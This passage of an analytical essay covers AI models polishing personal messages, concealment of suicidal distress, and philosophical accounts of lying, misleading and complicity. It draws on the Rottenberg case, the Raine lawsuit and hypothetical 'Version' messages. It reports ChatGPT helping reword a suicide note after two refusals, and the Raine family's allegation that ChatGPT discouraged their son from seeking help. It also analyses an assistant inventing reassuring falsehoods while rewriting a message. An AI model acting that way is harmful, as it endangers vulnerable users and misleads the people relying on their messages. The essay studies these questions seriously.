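The best-documented case involving AI is that of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described it in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025). Reiley later shared Rottenberg's ChatGPT conversations, which ran to nearly 1,800 pages, with NPR, which reported on them in August 2026.

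Rottenberg left her job as a health policy analyst in 2024 and spent the summer travelling. That autumn she complained of anxiety and poor sleep. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, her parents attributed this to her search for a new job. Around Thanksgiving she used the word "depression" for the first time. She moved in with her parents, who found her a therapist and consulted doctors about her physical symptoms. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself.

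In RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*, Reiley calls her "very open-book" and extroverted, a person whom everyone felt they knew. Her case shows how self-concealment differs from low self-disclosure. Her family had heard her talk freely about herself for years, which made it harder for them to suspect that she was leaving something out.

Meanwhile she was confiding in ChatGPT, which she had set up as a therapist called Harry using instructions she found on Reddit. Reiley told RNZ that the instructions included not betraying her confidence. WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple* adds that the instructions also included not referring her to mental health professionals. She told Harry that she had suicidal thoughts and, in early November, that she planned to end her life after Thanksgiving but did not want to because of what it would do to her family. She also wrote that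 she was seeing a therapist but not being truthful with her, and that she did not plan to tell anyone about these thoughts.

ChatGPT repeatedly advised her to get help, despite the instruction not to. It recommended a therapist, a safety plan, a list of emergency contacts and 988, the crisis line that people in the United States can call or text. When she described her plan, it urged her to reach out to someone immediately. NPR showed the conversations to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity. Whiteside criticized the chatbot for never exploring why Rottenberg would not tell her therapist and for not helping her find a way to do so.

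Rottenberg told her parents in December that she was suicidal, so NPR's headline is not quite accurate. According to Reiley's essay, she immediately assured them that they didn't have to worry and described the crisis as something that would pass. Her parents therefore knew about her suicidal thoughts but not how serious they were. Her therapist, according to Reiley, did not know about them at all. Like the woman who told her therapist only about her thoughts, Rottenberg gave a partial account and reassured her listeners, and she had no history of mental illness.

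Rottenberg also asked ChatGPT for help with the note she left for her parents. It refused twice and complied the third time. NPR says the chatbot wrote the note, but Reiley's essay says Rottenberg asked it to improve one. In RTÉ's *The real-life dangers of AI therapy*, Reiley says her daughter already had a draft, which sounded much more like her, and wanted it reworded to hurt her family less.

Her parents felt from the first reading that the note did not sound like her, but they learned why only months later. This is some evidence that close relatives can notice a change of voice. However, they were reading the note on the day she died, much more closely than people read an ordinary text message. Even relatives who notice that a message sounds wrong may not work out how its writer feels.

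### Confiding in a chatbot and polishing a message

Rottenberg mostly confided in ChatGPT rather than using it to polish her messages to other people. A person who confides in a chatbot tells it something she might have told someone else, but this doesn't change the wording of the messages she sends. Neither Reiley nor NPR reports that Rottenberg used ChatGPT to reword anything she sent her parents or therapist, apart from the final note. Her parents also lived with her during her last months. The case is therefore not evidence that polished messages hid her distress while she was alive.

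Reiley told NPR that if her daughter had not had the chatbot to confide in, there would probably have been "more spillover into her relationships with real people", and her daughter might still be alive. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused the death.

Her view is plausible. If people who hide distress feel a growing urge to tell someone, as Larson and colleagues think, telling a chatbot could relieve that urge without informing anyone who could help. But nobody can test what one person would have done without a chatbot. More than half of people with suicidal thoughts tell nobody, and most of those in the pooled studies had no chatbot to tell, so Rottenberg might have kept silent without one too. Confiding in ChatGPT also did not stop her from telling her parents something in December, after months of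 talking to it.

Researchers could study the question by following many people with suicidal thoughts and recording when they confide in a chatbot and when they tell a person. They would have to account for people using chatbots more when they feel worse. The question matters because many people may be affected. OpenAI said in late 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With the 900 million users it cites, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. It is unknown how many of them would otherwise have told a relative or a doctor.

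OpenAI told NPR that the case was heartbreaking and that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses. The company now offers an optional way to alert a contact the user has chosen.

Matthew and Maria Raine make a stronger accusation in their lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in a California court in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. 404 Media's *ChatGPT encouraged suicidal teen not to seek help, lawsuit claims* reports their allegation that the chatbot discouraged him from seeking help, whereas Rottenberg's conversations contain repeated advice to seek it. According to *ChatGPT killed my son* (2025), the Raines also allege that ChatGPT started no emergency procedure after he disclosed a suicide attempt, and that OpenAI failed to warn parents about the product's risks. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court that November, arguing that Adam had misused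 ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

These are claims by the two sides in a lawsuit, not findings. If the Raines are right, the chatbot took the place of people who might have helped their son and also steered him away from them. That still would not show that relatives misread messages an assistant had polished. The complaint describes suicide notes in the chat logs, but the allegations about seeking help and warning parents concern what Adam told the chatbot and how it replied.

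### Accounts that patients prepare with AI

AI can also help people say more. The evidence comes mainly from *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 408 South Korean psychiatrists in late 2025. Of these, 218 described a memorable experience with AI in their work. Some patients now arrive with summaries a chatbot helped them prepare, or use its answers to organise what they want to say.

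One psychiatrist described a patient who regularly discussed their concerns with AI, brought a summary to the clinic and asked for the doctor's opinion. The conversations covered clinically important matters, and the psychiatrist thought the summary made good use of a short appointment. Another patient asked ChatGPT to help organise a written account of a difficult situation and the feelings it had caused, rather than to offer comfort. The patient put into words emotions that had been hard to process, and the psychiatrist saw the symptoms improve.

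A third patient, who had rarely told anyone what they were thinking, spoke more openly about thoughts and feelings during treatment after using a chatbot. Talking to a chatbot seems to have been practice for talking to a person, which is the opposite of what Reiley fears. Other psychiatrists mentioned someone who came for treatment because AI had advised it, and someone with suicidal thoughts who reached services after a chatbot gave them a crisis line number.

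These accounts show that AI help can go with greater disclosure, but not how often it does. Kim and colleagues asked for memorable events, which are likely to be unusual ones, and there is no comparison to show whether the same patients would have opened up anyway. The psychiatrists could recognise when a summary contained something new, but a well-organised summary that left out suicidal thoughts would have looked just as helpful to them.

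In one case, a patient told ChatGPT only about the symptoms they acknowledged, and it suggested a diagnosis that differed from their psychiatrist's. The patient then lost trust in the psychiatrist, whose diagnosis turned out to be right. The psychiatrist knew enough to see what was missing, but a doctor hearing a fluent account of the same selected symptoms from a new patient might not.

In the studies Hallford and colleagues pooled, people disclosed suicidal thoughts more often in writing online than aloud, which offers some indirect support for the hopeful view. Writing may make it easier to say something shameful, perhaps because the writer doesn't have to watch the listener's face. The people who wrote online may also have been more willing to disclose in the first place. But if writing online does help, an assistant could help further by suggesting words to people who can't find their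 own.

The same tool could therefore either hide the daughter's distress or help her disclose it. If she asks it to help her tell her mother how bad things are without frightening her, the result may be clearer than her own draft, which mentions that "everything feels pointless" between an account of a bad night and an apology. The tool would still remove the signs of hurried typing, but her mother would no longer need them to guess that something was wrong.

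### Voice, visits and questionnaires

A reader who cannot rely on a written message can find out how someone is in other ways. On the phone, the mother can hear whether her daughter sounds flat or tired, and can ask a question her daughter has not prepared for. If she visits, she can see whether her daughter is eating, washing and getting out of bed. Many of the Korean psychiatrists thought that chatbots could not adequately detect such nonverbal signs, which is a reason to use a summary to start a consultation rather than to replace one.

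The Rottenberg case is a warning against trusting these channels too much. Her therapist talked with her, and her parents saw her every day. In the mornings her parents noticed that she had been on her phone for a while, Reiley told NPR, but it did not occur to them that she was spending hours with a chatbot. People can control what they say in person as well as in a text, and those around them often attribute other signs to something ordinary, such as a job search.

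A clinician who uses a questionnaire to ask directly about suicidal thoughts doesn't have to infer them from a patient's wording, but still depends on an honest answer. One woman in *I just held it to myself* was more open on a screening form than when she talked to her providers afterwards. She feared that her results would lead someone to commit her to hospital, and she played down her thoughts of harming herself. Comparing a patient's written answers with what she says later can therefore reveal that she is playing down her distress, provided the clinician asks about the difference without making her regret her answers.

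*Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians* (2025), a cross-national study, supports assessing indirect signs of risk as well as what a patient says about suicide. For example, a clinician may still notice a recent loss or worsening sleep when a patient denies suicidal thoughts. A relative can similarly pay attention to cancelled visits and unanswered calls, which an assistant cannot reword. In the daughter's case, her mother knows in all three versions that she has cancelled and that it is not the first time.

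Polishing therefore matters most when readers rely almost entirely on writing, as do parents whose adult children live abroad and prefer texting, and counsellors on chat-only services. It matters much less to a family doctor who reads one polished message and sees the patient the next day. Even a small loss of information could matter to the parent or counsellor, because a worrying message often prompts someone to phone or visit. A mother reassured by Version B may never make the call in which she would have heard her daughter's voice.

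## Whether polishing counts as deception, and whose deception it is

Version B leaves the mother with a false belief, but that alone doesn't show that anyone deceived her, since a stopped clock can also give people false beliefs. Whether the daughter acted dishonestly, and whether the assistant shared in the dishonesty, depends on what she stated, what she was trying to do and what her mother could be expected to understand.

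### Lying, misleading, deceiving and withholding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, under which a person lies by stating something they believe to be false to someone else, intending that person to believe it is true. An honest mistake is therefore not a lie, but a statement can be a lie even if it fools nobody. Lying also requires words or some agreed code, so someone who fakes a smile or a limp isn't lying.

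Some philosophers think a liar need not intend to deceive. Thomas Carson's example is a student who cheated but tells a dean that he didn't. He knows that the dean won't believe him but punishes only students who confess. On Carson's view, the student is lying because he vouches for something he believes to be false. Jennifer Saul similarly holds that people lie only when they believe they are in a "warranting context", where making a statement means guaranteeing that it is true.

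A true statement can mislead. Viebahn (2021), in *The Lying-Misleading Distinction*, discusses Saul's example of a dying woman who asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he died soon afterwards. Answering "He's fine" would be a lie. The doctor could instead say "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", which is true but leaves the woman to draw the false conclusion herself. A common test is to imagine accusing the doctor of lying. After giving the true answer, the doctor could consistently reply that she never claimed the son was fine today, but she could not consistently deny trying to deceive.

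People can also mislead without meaning to. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, describes a health official who truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 rates are falling, without considering that many listeners don't know about a shortage of tests. She calls this negligent misleading. If the official instead announces a falling rate without checking and is wrong, the announcement is a negligent falsehood.

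In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson roughly defines deception as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. Under this definition, a lie that nobody believes is only an attempt to deceive. A person can also deceive without making a statement, as in Kant's example of a man who packs a bag as though going on holiday in order to catch a thief.

Philosophers disagree about whether withholding, which leaves someone without a true belief, can be deception. In their 1977 paper *The Intent to Deceive*, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted preventing someone from learning a truth as "negative" deception, and thought people could deceive by omission and even unintentionally. The usual objection is that ignorance differs from error, as not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from believing it is Riga. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* gives a middle position, on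 which deliberate withholding is deception if it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion.

The narrower definition of deception, which requires the false belief to be intended, suits polished messages better. Under Chisholm and Feehan's broad definition, a daughter who corrected her spelling out of habit would deceive her mother if her mother might otherwise have noticed that she was tired. Deception would then be so common that calling something deceptive would hardly be a criticism.

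### The definitions applied to the daughter's message

Version A is not a lie, and it would normally not be deception either, because the mother still reads every fact in the draft. If the daughter had her typing tidied to make her mother think she was coping, that would be an attempt to deceive, but it would probably fail while the message still included the words "everything feels pointless".

Version B is not a lie, because the daughter never claims to be well. Whether it is deception depends on her aim. If she wants her mother to think she is only tired, and her mother comes to think so, the daughter has deceived her with true statements, which philosophers call paltering. But if she only wants to cancel the visit without a long conversation about her health, she is withholding information, and her mother's false belief is a side effect.

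One way to tell the two aims apart is to imagine that her mother learns the truth from someone else and tactfully leaves her alone. The daughter has then avoided the conversation, but she has failed to seem merely tired.

People are also responsible for some side effects. The daughter may foresee that her mother will draw the wrong conclusion, and know that her mother would come at once if told the truth. If the daughter tapped "rewrite" and sent the result without considering how it would read, she may have misled her mother negligently. Saul expects less care from a bartender chatting with a friend than from a health official. A text about Sunday is closer to the bartender's chat, but the mother has no better source on how her daughter feels.

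Version C is a lie if the daughter has read it and wants her mother to believe it, and it becomes deception once her mother believes it. If the daughter sent it unread, it would be a negligent falsehood rather than a lie, because she had no beliefs or intentions about a sentence she had never seen.

Whether Version C is worse than Version B depends partly on how misleading compares with lying, which philosophers dispute. In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), Saul argues that deliberately misleading someone is no better than lying, other things being equal. *Better lie* defends the stronger claim that misleading is generally worse, because it exploits the listener's willingness to work out what the speaker means. In *Liar!* (2013), Webber argues instead that the two damage credibility in different ways and that lying deserves stronger condemnation. In *What's the Good of Language?*, Berstler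 argues that liars act unfairly because they break a convention of truthfulness on which language depends, whereas people who merely mislead keep to it.

Either message could persuade the mother not to phone, so her immediate loss could be the same. Webber's point matters more if she later found out. After discovering Version B, she would learn to ask her daughter direct questions, whereas after discovering Version C, she could no longer rely on the answers. That is a good reason to prefer Version B, even though it isn't harmless.

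### Facts, feelings and effort

The encyclopedia entry distinguishes words, which have their meaning by convention, from natural signs, which indicate what caused them. The cues in the daughter's typing are natural signs, so she can use them to deceive but not to lie, much as someone faking an accent can deceive while saying only true things.

A polished message can therefore be accurate in one respect and misleading in another. "It's been a busy week" misstates a fact. The even tone of Version B misrepresents how the daughter feels. A letter for a grandmother's 80th birthday might be accurate and express real affection, but still give her the false impression that her grandchild's partner spent an evening writing it.

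Whether a false impression of effort counts as deception depends on intention. Many people polish a message to make it clear and never think about how much effort the reader will assume they made. Someone who hopes their grandmother will be touched by the time they seem to have spent on a message is trying to deceive her.

### The case that ordinary polishing is not deception

In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), the sociologist Erving Goffman described everyday behaviour as performance. People manage the impression they give, and their audience usually helps them keep it up. A tired host smiles at the guests, and the guests don't look for signs of fatigue. On this view, a calm email, like a clean shirt, shows that the sender has made herself presentable, and nobody takes it as a report on her state of mind.

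The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended reticence in his 1998 essay *Concealment and Exposure*. Metapsychology's *Concealment And Exposure* describes its context as the scandal over Bill Clinton and Monica Lewinsky, which was then under way. Gardner, reviewing the collection *Concealment and Exposure and Other Essays*, explains that Nagel wanted a form of civility that leaves people's private attitudes alone. Nagel also thought that much reticence is perfectly honest, because people generally know the conventions behind it. People don't usually expect, for example, to hear everything an acquaintance thinks of them.

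In *The Structure of Open Secrets*, Berstler gives the example of a grandmother whose will unfairly favours her son Chet. The whole family, including Chet, knows this. When Chet calls the will fair, his relative Amelia replies, "Yes. Thank goodness." She deceives nobody, and the pretence prevents a quarrel that might drive Chet away. Berstler connects this with Nagel's view that leaving an obvious conflict unmentioned is sometimes the only way to preserve a relationship.

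Getting help with wording doesn't seem deceptive in itself. Authors have editors, politicians have speechwriters, and people who can't find words for a bereaved neighbour buy a card with a printed message. Few people would call any of this deception, and it is hard to see why help from an AI assistant would be different.

The daughter can appeal to all of this. Her mother knows that adult children don't report every low mood, and a calm text that leaves one out is the ordinary tact Nagel defended.

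### When a convention excuses a performance

These examples are innocent because the audience understands what is going on. The encyclopedia entry discusses a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor, "Madam is not at home." The servant isn't lying if he only wants to convey that it is a bad time to call, but he can intend that only if he believes the visitor understands the phrase that way. Carson makes a similar point about two hardened negotiators who each expect the other to misstate the highest price they would pay. Neither is vouching for the figure, so on Carson's account neither lies.

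Such cases depend on joint knowledge, which Berstler defines as both people knowing something, both knowing that they both know it, and so on without end. Chet's relatives have joint knowledge that the will is unfair. The mother and daughter don't have joint knowledge of the daughter's despair, because the mother doesn't know about it. Berstler distinguishes declining to acknowledge what both people know from declining to reveal something. In the example, "I need a quiet day" hides how ill the daughter is. If her mother had visited on Friday and seen how ill she was, the same sentence would be a tactful way of not mentioning it.

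There isn't yet a settled convention about AI help. People know that the sender of a printed card didn't write the verse, but Zhu and Molnar found that readers who hear nothing about AI judge a message as if the sender had written it alone. A sender therefore can't rely on readers to allow for AI help, because most of them don't. Correcting spelling is a partial exception, since the practice is old and readers seldom draw important conclusions from correct spelling.

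Whether a sender is deceiving anyone depends on what she thinks readers understand, and she may be wrong about that. A student who believes that every instructor assumes AI help isn't deceiving his instructor, even if his mistake is careless, because he doesn't intend the instructor to think that he wrote alone.

In time, everyone may come to assume AI help. Readers would then stop drawing conclusions from graceful wording or a calm tone, which would remove much of the deception about effort and some of the deception about feelings. It would not excuse Version C, just as a president is responsible for stating a falsehood in a speech even though everyone knows that presidents have speechwriters. Even Version B could mislead by leaving things out, including to a mother who ignored its tone.

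### Ghostwriter, translator or tool

If the daughter reads Version C and sends it, she is the one who lies, even if she typed none of it. People can lie through an intermediary that isn't a person, as in the encyclopedia's example of someone who enters false answers at a cash machine. The daughter makes the message's statements her own by sending it under her name. The assistant addressed its draft to her, and she knew it was false, so the draft deceived nobody until she sent it.

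The daughter can't pass responsibility to the assistant by having it choose the words. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, compares someone who asks a friend to commit a murder, expecting a 60% chance that he will, with someone who builds a machine that has a 60% chance of killing the victim. If the victim dies, the asker and the builder are responsible on the same basis. By the same reasoning, the daughter is responsible for a lie she requested, whether the assistant is more like a friend or a machine.

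Bazargan-Forward also argues that when someone agrees to act at another person's request, the person who asked can be liable for what the helper foreseeably does to achieve the goal. This could extend to a daughter who lets her phone reply to her mother unsupervised. If she knows its replies tend to be cheerful, she is partly responsible for a false "feeling great" that she never saw.

The assistant's own position is harder to describe. When it rewrites a message on request, it resembles a ghostwriter. The client answers for the contents, but a ghostwriter who knowingly supplies a falsehood shares the blame. However, a ghostwriter usually knows the client and the background, while the assistant may have only what the user typed, such as four fragments about Sunday.

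A translator has a duty to preserve the meaning, partly because the client often cannot check the result. If a user writes in her first language and the assistant translates her despair as "I've been a bit down", she hasn't tried to mislead anyone. The fault lies with the assistant or the company that supplies it.

The assistant is also a tool, and when it only corrects an apostrophe, it is no more to blame for a user's lie than a pen would be. The comparison is weaker when the assistant receives a despairing draft and returns "I'm feeling great", because the assistant wrote the false sentence. But blaming it the way people blame a ghostwriter assumes that it has beliefs and can choose freely, which is disputed. Even if that dispute is unresolved, the same questions about knowledge and contribution apply to the company that decides how its assistant responds to such requests.

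### What complicity requires

Complicity is responsibility for knowingly contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) describe an accomplice as someone who makes a secondary causal contribution to the wrong. People who commit a wrong together are all principals, and each is fully responsible. Someone whose involvement had no causal effect, such as a person who forgives a wrong that is wholly in the past, is not complicit.

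Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, draws the minimal conditions for complicity from Lepora and Goodin's book. The helper must contribute voluntarily to the wrong, and she must know, or be in a position where she should know, both that the other person is doing or planning something wrong and that her act will contribute to it. This threshold is low, and someone who crosses it "has a case to answer" but may have a good answer, according to *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* in Ethics & International Affairs.

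An assistant that composed "I'm feeling great" clearly contributed to the mother's false belief, even if the daughter could have typed the sentence herself. Katz gives the example of a measure that needs three votes and gets four. Each voter helped to pass it, although it would have passed without any one of them. But if the daughter wrote the sentence and the assistant only added an apostrophe, the assistant contributed almost nothing to the false belief.

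Christopher Kutz denies that complicity requires a causal contribution. Bazargan-Forward explains that for Kutz, complicity depends on the accomplice's "participatory intentions", roughly the intention to do one's part in something a group is doing. On that view, an assistant asked for a warmer message has taken part in writing a warm message, but it would take part in deceiving the mother only if it had accepted that as its task.

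Legal thinkers disagree about whether a helper must intend a crime to succeed to be complicit in it. The American judge Learned Hand required this in a 1938 case, while others think it is enough that the helper knows what the help is for. Under Hand's test, an assistant that merely follows instructions would almost never be complicit. Under the knowledge test, much depends on what the user types. If a daughter pastes in "everything feels pointless" and asks the assistant to convince her mother that she feels great, the conflict is obvious. If she types only "cant make sunday, busy week but feeling great", nothing suggests that it is false.

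Even the full draft leaves a lot out. The two women may have talked for an hour the night before, or the daughter may have exaggerated and then reconsidered. An assistant that sees only the draft cannot know whether either happened, and it would be unreasonable to expect it to guess.

**A wrong by someone else.** If the daughter is entitled to keep her health private, she does not wrong her mother by sending Version B to avoid the subject, and helping her with it cannot be complicity. Version C is more doubtful, because people disagree about whether a reassuring lie to a parent is wrong. Even if it is, the wrong may be small.

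Complicity is also the wrong charge when the assistant introduces the falsehood. Suppose the daughter asks for something that "sounds better", gets Version C and sends it without reading it closely. She was careless, but she didn't intend to deceive anyone, so the assistant wasn't helping her deceive. Making up the "feeling great" was the assistant's error, or the company's, and is closer to Saul's negligent falsehood.

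Lepora and Goodin also treat complicity as a matter of degree. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* expresses their account as a formula for how much blame a helper deserves:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the helper's responsibility, which depends on whether the helper acts voluntarily, knows that the act contributes to the plan, and knows that the plan is wrong. B is how bad the wrong is, C is how much the helper contributes, and S is how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The table applies the formula to invented values between 0 and 1 and assumes that the assistant never shares the purpose of deceiving the mother.

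| Request to the assistant | R | B | C | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Convince my mother I'm well", with the full draft | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
| "Make this calmer", with the full draft | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| "Fix the spelling" of a false message, with no sign that it is false | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

Nobody can measure these quantities, so the results are only illustrations, but the structure is useful. R appears in both terms, so a helper who could not have known about the wrong deserves no blame, however badly things turn out. But under this account, unlike under Hand's test, a helper can deserve blame without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose.

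### Four hard cases

Suppose a man is sorry that he forgot his sister's operation, but everything he writes sounds like an excuse, so he asks an assistant to help him apologise. If the result expresses what he feels, his sister will rightly believe that he is sorry. She may also think the words came easily to him. That could matter because, as Khadpe and colleagues suggest, people assume that someone who is really warm can express it directly without much trouble. The assumption is unfair to this man, and his own clumsy draft might have misled his sister about him more than the polished one does.

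The help becomes deceptive if the assistant gives him insights he hasn't had. A sentence such as "I've thought a lot about how alone you must have felt" is false if he hasn't. If he reads the sentence, realises that she must have felt alone and spends some time thinking about it, he can send it honestly.

Condolences are different because the sender may feel nothing. When a colleague's father dies, people who never met him write "I'm so sorry for your loss", and the colleague doesn't assume they are all grieving. The phrase works much as "Madam is not at home" does between people who understand it, so an assistant can supply it without deceiving anyone. But the assistant may make the message more personal by writing that the sender "keeps thinking about his kindness". That is no longer a formula, and if the sender never met the man, it is a lie, and one the colleague may treasure. The assistant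 may not know whether they met, so the sender has to catch the error.

Whether a patient's false "I'm fine" is a lie also depends on the setting. It is a courtesy in reply to a doctor's greeting in the corridor, but in a written answer to a question about suicidal thoughts, it is a lie if the patient knows it is false, because the doctor will rely on it to decide on treatment. Writing "I'd rather not discuss that" would be withholding, and the doctor would at least know that the question was still open.

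If the patient's draft mentions such thoughts and the patient asks the assistant to replace them with "no concerns", the assistant knows about the thoughts and plays a large part in hiding them from the doctor. This wrongs the doctor, though the wrong is fairly small. The patient is the one in danger, and complicity describes that problem poorly because it means helping someone wrong another person. Any strong objection to writing "no concerns" therefore has to rest mainly on the patient's safety.

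Finally, suppose a woman preparing to leave a violent partner asks an assistant to make this text sound relaxed: "All fine, at my sister's, home by six." She is not at her sister's and will not be home. On the traditional definition she is lying, but some philosophers have tried to avoid that conclusion. Kant thought that a man who falsely says "I have no money" to a thief holding him by the throat is not lying, because the thief knows he has no right to demand the truth. Chisholm and Feehan agreed, but argued that it is not a lie because the victim doesn't believe the thief is justified in trusting him. That explanation fits the woman badly, because her safety depends on sounding as trustworthy as before.

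In the seventeenth century, Hugo Grotius held that a statement is a lie only if it violates the hearer's right to judge freely, and that a hearer can lose this right when an innocent life is at stake. Alan Donagan held that a lie must be made freely, so what people say under duress doesn't count. Critics answer that one can lie to a would-be murderer, whether or not one should. It seems simpler to accept that the woman deceives her partner and is justified in doing so. She does not wrong him, so an assistant that helps her is not complicit in a wrong.

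But the violent partner could take her phone and ask the same assistant to make a text to her sister sound relaxed: "All fine, just tired, will call next week." He would be wronging both women. Yet his request, like hers, would be to adjust the tone of a short, reassuring message, so the assistant could not tell from the draft alone who was asking.

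## Whether the reader's interests should limit the help

An assistant can help with a message without sharing in any wrong and still leave the reader worse off. The daughter may have every right to send Version B, yet because of it her mother might stay at home on the one Sunday when she was needed. The argument for limiting the help on such grounds has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some recipients have a legitimate interest in knowing how the sender is.
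2. Some polishing seriously sets that interest back.
3. The assistant can foresee this.
4. The interest sometimes outweighs the user's claim to control her self-presentation.
5. So the assistant should sometimes limit or change its help.

All four premises could be true without supporting the conclusion, because each might be true of different messages. An employer's loss from a polished cover letter is small and easy to foresee, while a mother's loss may be serious but impossible for the assistant to see. The argument needs at least one kind of message that satisfies all four premises. It also assumes that an assistant, or the company responsible for it, should not contribute to a serious loss that nothing outweighs, which few people would deny about a human secretary.

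A childminder's message to parents may be a case where the reader's interests should limit the help. Suppose she drafts an evening text to the parents of a two-year-old: "good day, ate all her lunch, i blacked out for a few mins but fine now". She asks an assistant to leave out the blackout and make the text cheerful. If the parents knew about the blackout, they would probably not bring their child the next morning.

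### Whether anyone is entitled to cues

A person has an interest in something if having it makes her better off, and a right to it only if other people owe it to her. Nobody seems to have a right to another person's cues. The daughter could hide how she is by sleeping before a visit, putting on make-up or saving her phone calls for good days, without wronging her mother. If parents had a right to cues, a daughter would violate it by learning to type properly.

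The objection doesn't refute Premise 1, which is only that recipients have an interest, but it does limit what that interest can support. Someone who walks home by the light of a neighbour's porch benefits from the light, but the neighbour may still switch it off, though he may not move the sign that keeps her out of the ditch. Similarly, recipients can reasonably expect others not to mislead them about something important, but they can't expect writers to leave in punctuation mistakes for them to judge by.

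How much a recipient can expect to know also depends on who she is and what she would do with the information. The mother of an adult daughter cares about her and may be able to help, but has no authority over her, and the daughter largely decides how much to tell her. The mother of a fifteen-year-old is legally responsible for her and has a much stronger claim to know.

A treating clinician has good reason to expect true answers about symptoms, because her patient has asked her for decisions that she can't make well without them. She doesn't have the same reason to expect them about matters unrelated to care. An employer needs to know whether an applicant can do the work, and an airline needs to know whether a pilot is fit to fly. Neither usually needs to know why someone sounded flat in an email, and an employer who finds out may hold it against that person.

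A violent man also wants to know where his partner is and how she feels. His interest isn't legitimate, because he would use the information to control or hurt her, so premise 1 doesn't cover it. The practical difficulty is that an assistant often can't tell his messages from hers.

### How much the reader loses

The research on cues gives premise 2 little support. Individual cues are weak, and nobody has tested whether relatives miss distress in polished messages. A mother who wonders how her child is doing can also phone. If polishing removed only cues, it would be hard to call the loss serious.

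The serious cases involve explicit statements, such as "I blacked out" or "everything feels pointless." A rewrite that drops them deprives the reader of plain information about the user, however weakly pronoun use correlates with depression. A critic can still point out that the user could have left the words out herself, as people hiding suicidal thoughts did long before ChatGPT.

This reduces the assistant's share of the loss, in some cases almost to nothing. The childminder hardly needs help, because deleting the mention of the blackout takes no skill. But someone who hasn't slept for three nights may be unable to write her mother a convincingly cheerful text on her own, so the assistant's help could determine whether her mother worries.

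### Harm to the reader and harm to the user

A mother who believes Version C may be harmed herself. She might go on a holiday she would have cancelled, or learn the truth months later and stop trusting her daughter's texts. These harms are usually modest. Most people worry more about harm to the daughter, who is the user. She might get worse while her mother, who could have helped, doesn't know.

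If the daughter had typed the same words into a private diary, she would have had no reader to mislead, but anyone who came across the entry would have just as much reason to ask whether she was safe. The concern is for her own welfare, and her mother matters to it as someone who could help.

The mother would also suffer terribly herself if her daughter died, but the prospect of that grief doesn't entitle her to the information. If it did, adults would have no medical privacy from relatives who loved them.

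The childminder can't consent on behalf of the parents or their child, so her wish to keep the blackout quiet counts for little. When the danger is to the user, as it is with the daughter, her wishes count for much more, and her mother may be the wrong person to tell. An assistant that is worried about the daughter can also talk to her directly, because she is the one using it.

### What an assistant can foresee

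An assistant that sees only a draft and a request can't tell what the mother already knows or how the daughter usually talks. If it treated every gloomy phrase as a warning, it would be wrong most of the time.

Foresight doesn't require certainty, though, and some requests make the user's aim fairly clear. The childminder has stated both the fact and her wish to hide it. So has a user who pastes in a despairing draft and asks for something that will convince her mother she is well. Premise 3 is plausible for requests like these but weak for "make this calmer".

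Memory may gradually help assistants foresee more. If the daughter said on Thursday that she had stopped eating, an assistant that remembers this could foresee that the breezy text she requests on Saturday might mislead its reader. But memories can mislead too, since she may be eating again by Saturday. In October 2026, OpenAI added a section on memory to its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the change, a model should not use what it remembers merely because it can. It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, misunderstood or wrong for the audience, and distinguish what the user said from what it inferred.

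### The user's claims

The user's most obvious claim is to privacy. People can't take back health information once they have shared it, and a mother may tell an aunt. A right to stay silent isn't enough to protect that privacy, because if the daughter normally explains why she is cancelling and this time writes "I'd rather not say", her mother will know at once that something is wrong. The daughter needs a message that sounds ordinary, and Version B gives her one.

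Autonomy matters separately, because the daughter is also deciding who will take part in her life. She may want to see a doctor before her mother hears anything, or she may know from experience that her mother would help by moving in for a month. If an assistant left a hint of despair in the text to prompt a phone call, it would be making that choice for her.

Being open can also do the user serious harm. A manager who learns that an employee is depressed may pass her over for a promotion without saying why. The employee can judge much better than an assistant whether this manager is likely to do that.

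Limits would also affect users unequally. A fluent writer can compose Version B in her head, so no software sees what she left out. Someone with dyslexia, or someone writing in a second language, may have to type out how she feels before she can get a presentable message. A rule that reacted to distress in the draft would therefore restrict the person who needs help writing, while the fluent writer could still hide whatever she liked.

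Such a rule could also lead people to stop confiding. The daughter could avoid it by deleting "everything feels pointless" before she asked for help, or by asking for a cheerful cancellation without giving a reason. The assistant would then have no sign of how she felt and could not suggest a crisis line. Some therapy clients already hide suicidal thoughts because they fear being sent to hospital.

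Together these claims are strong, but they don't cover everything. They justify silence more than they justify false statements, since the daughter can keep her health private without claiming to feel great. They also apply only to a person's own life, so the childminder can appeal to privacy about her health in general, but not about blackouts that happen while she is looking after someone else's child.

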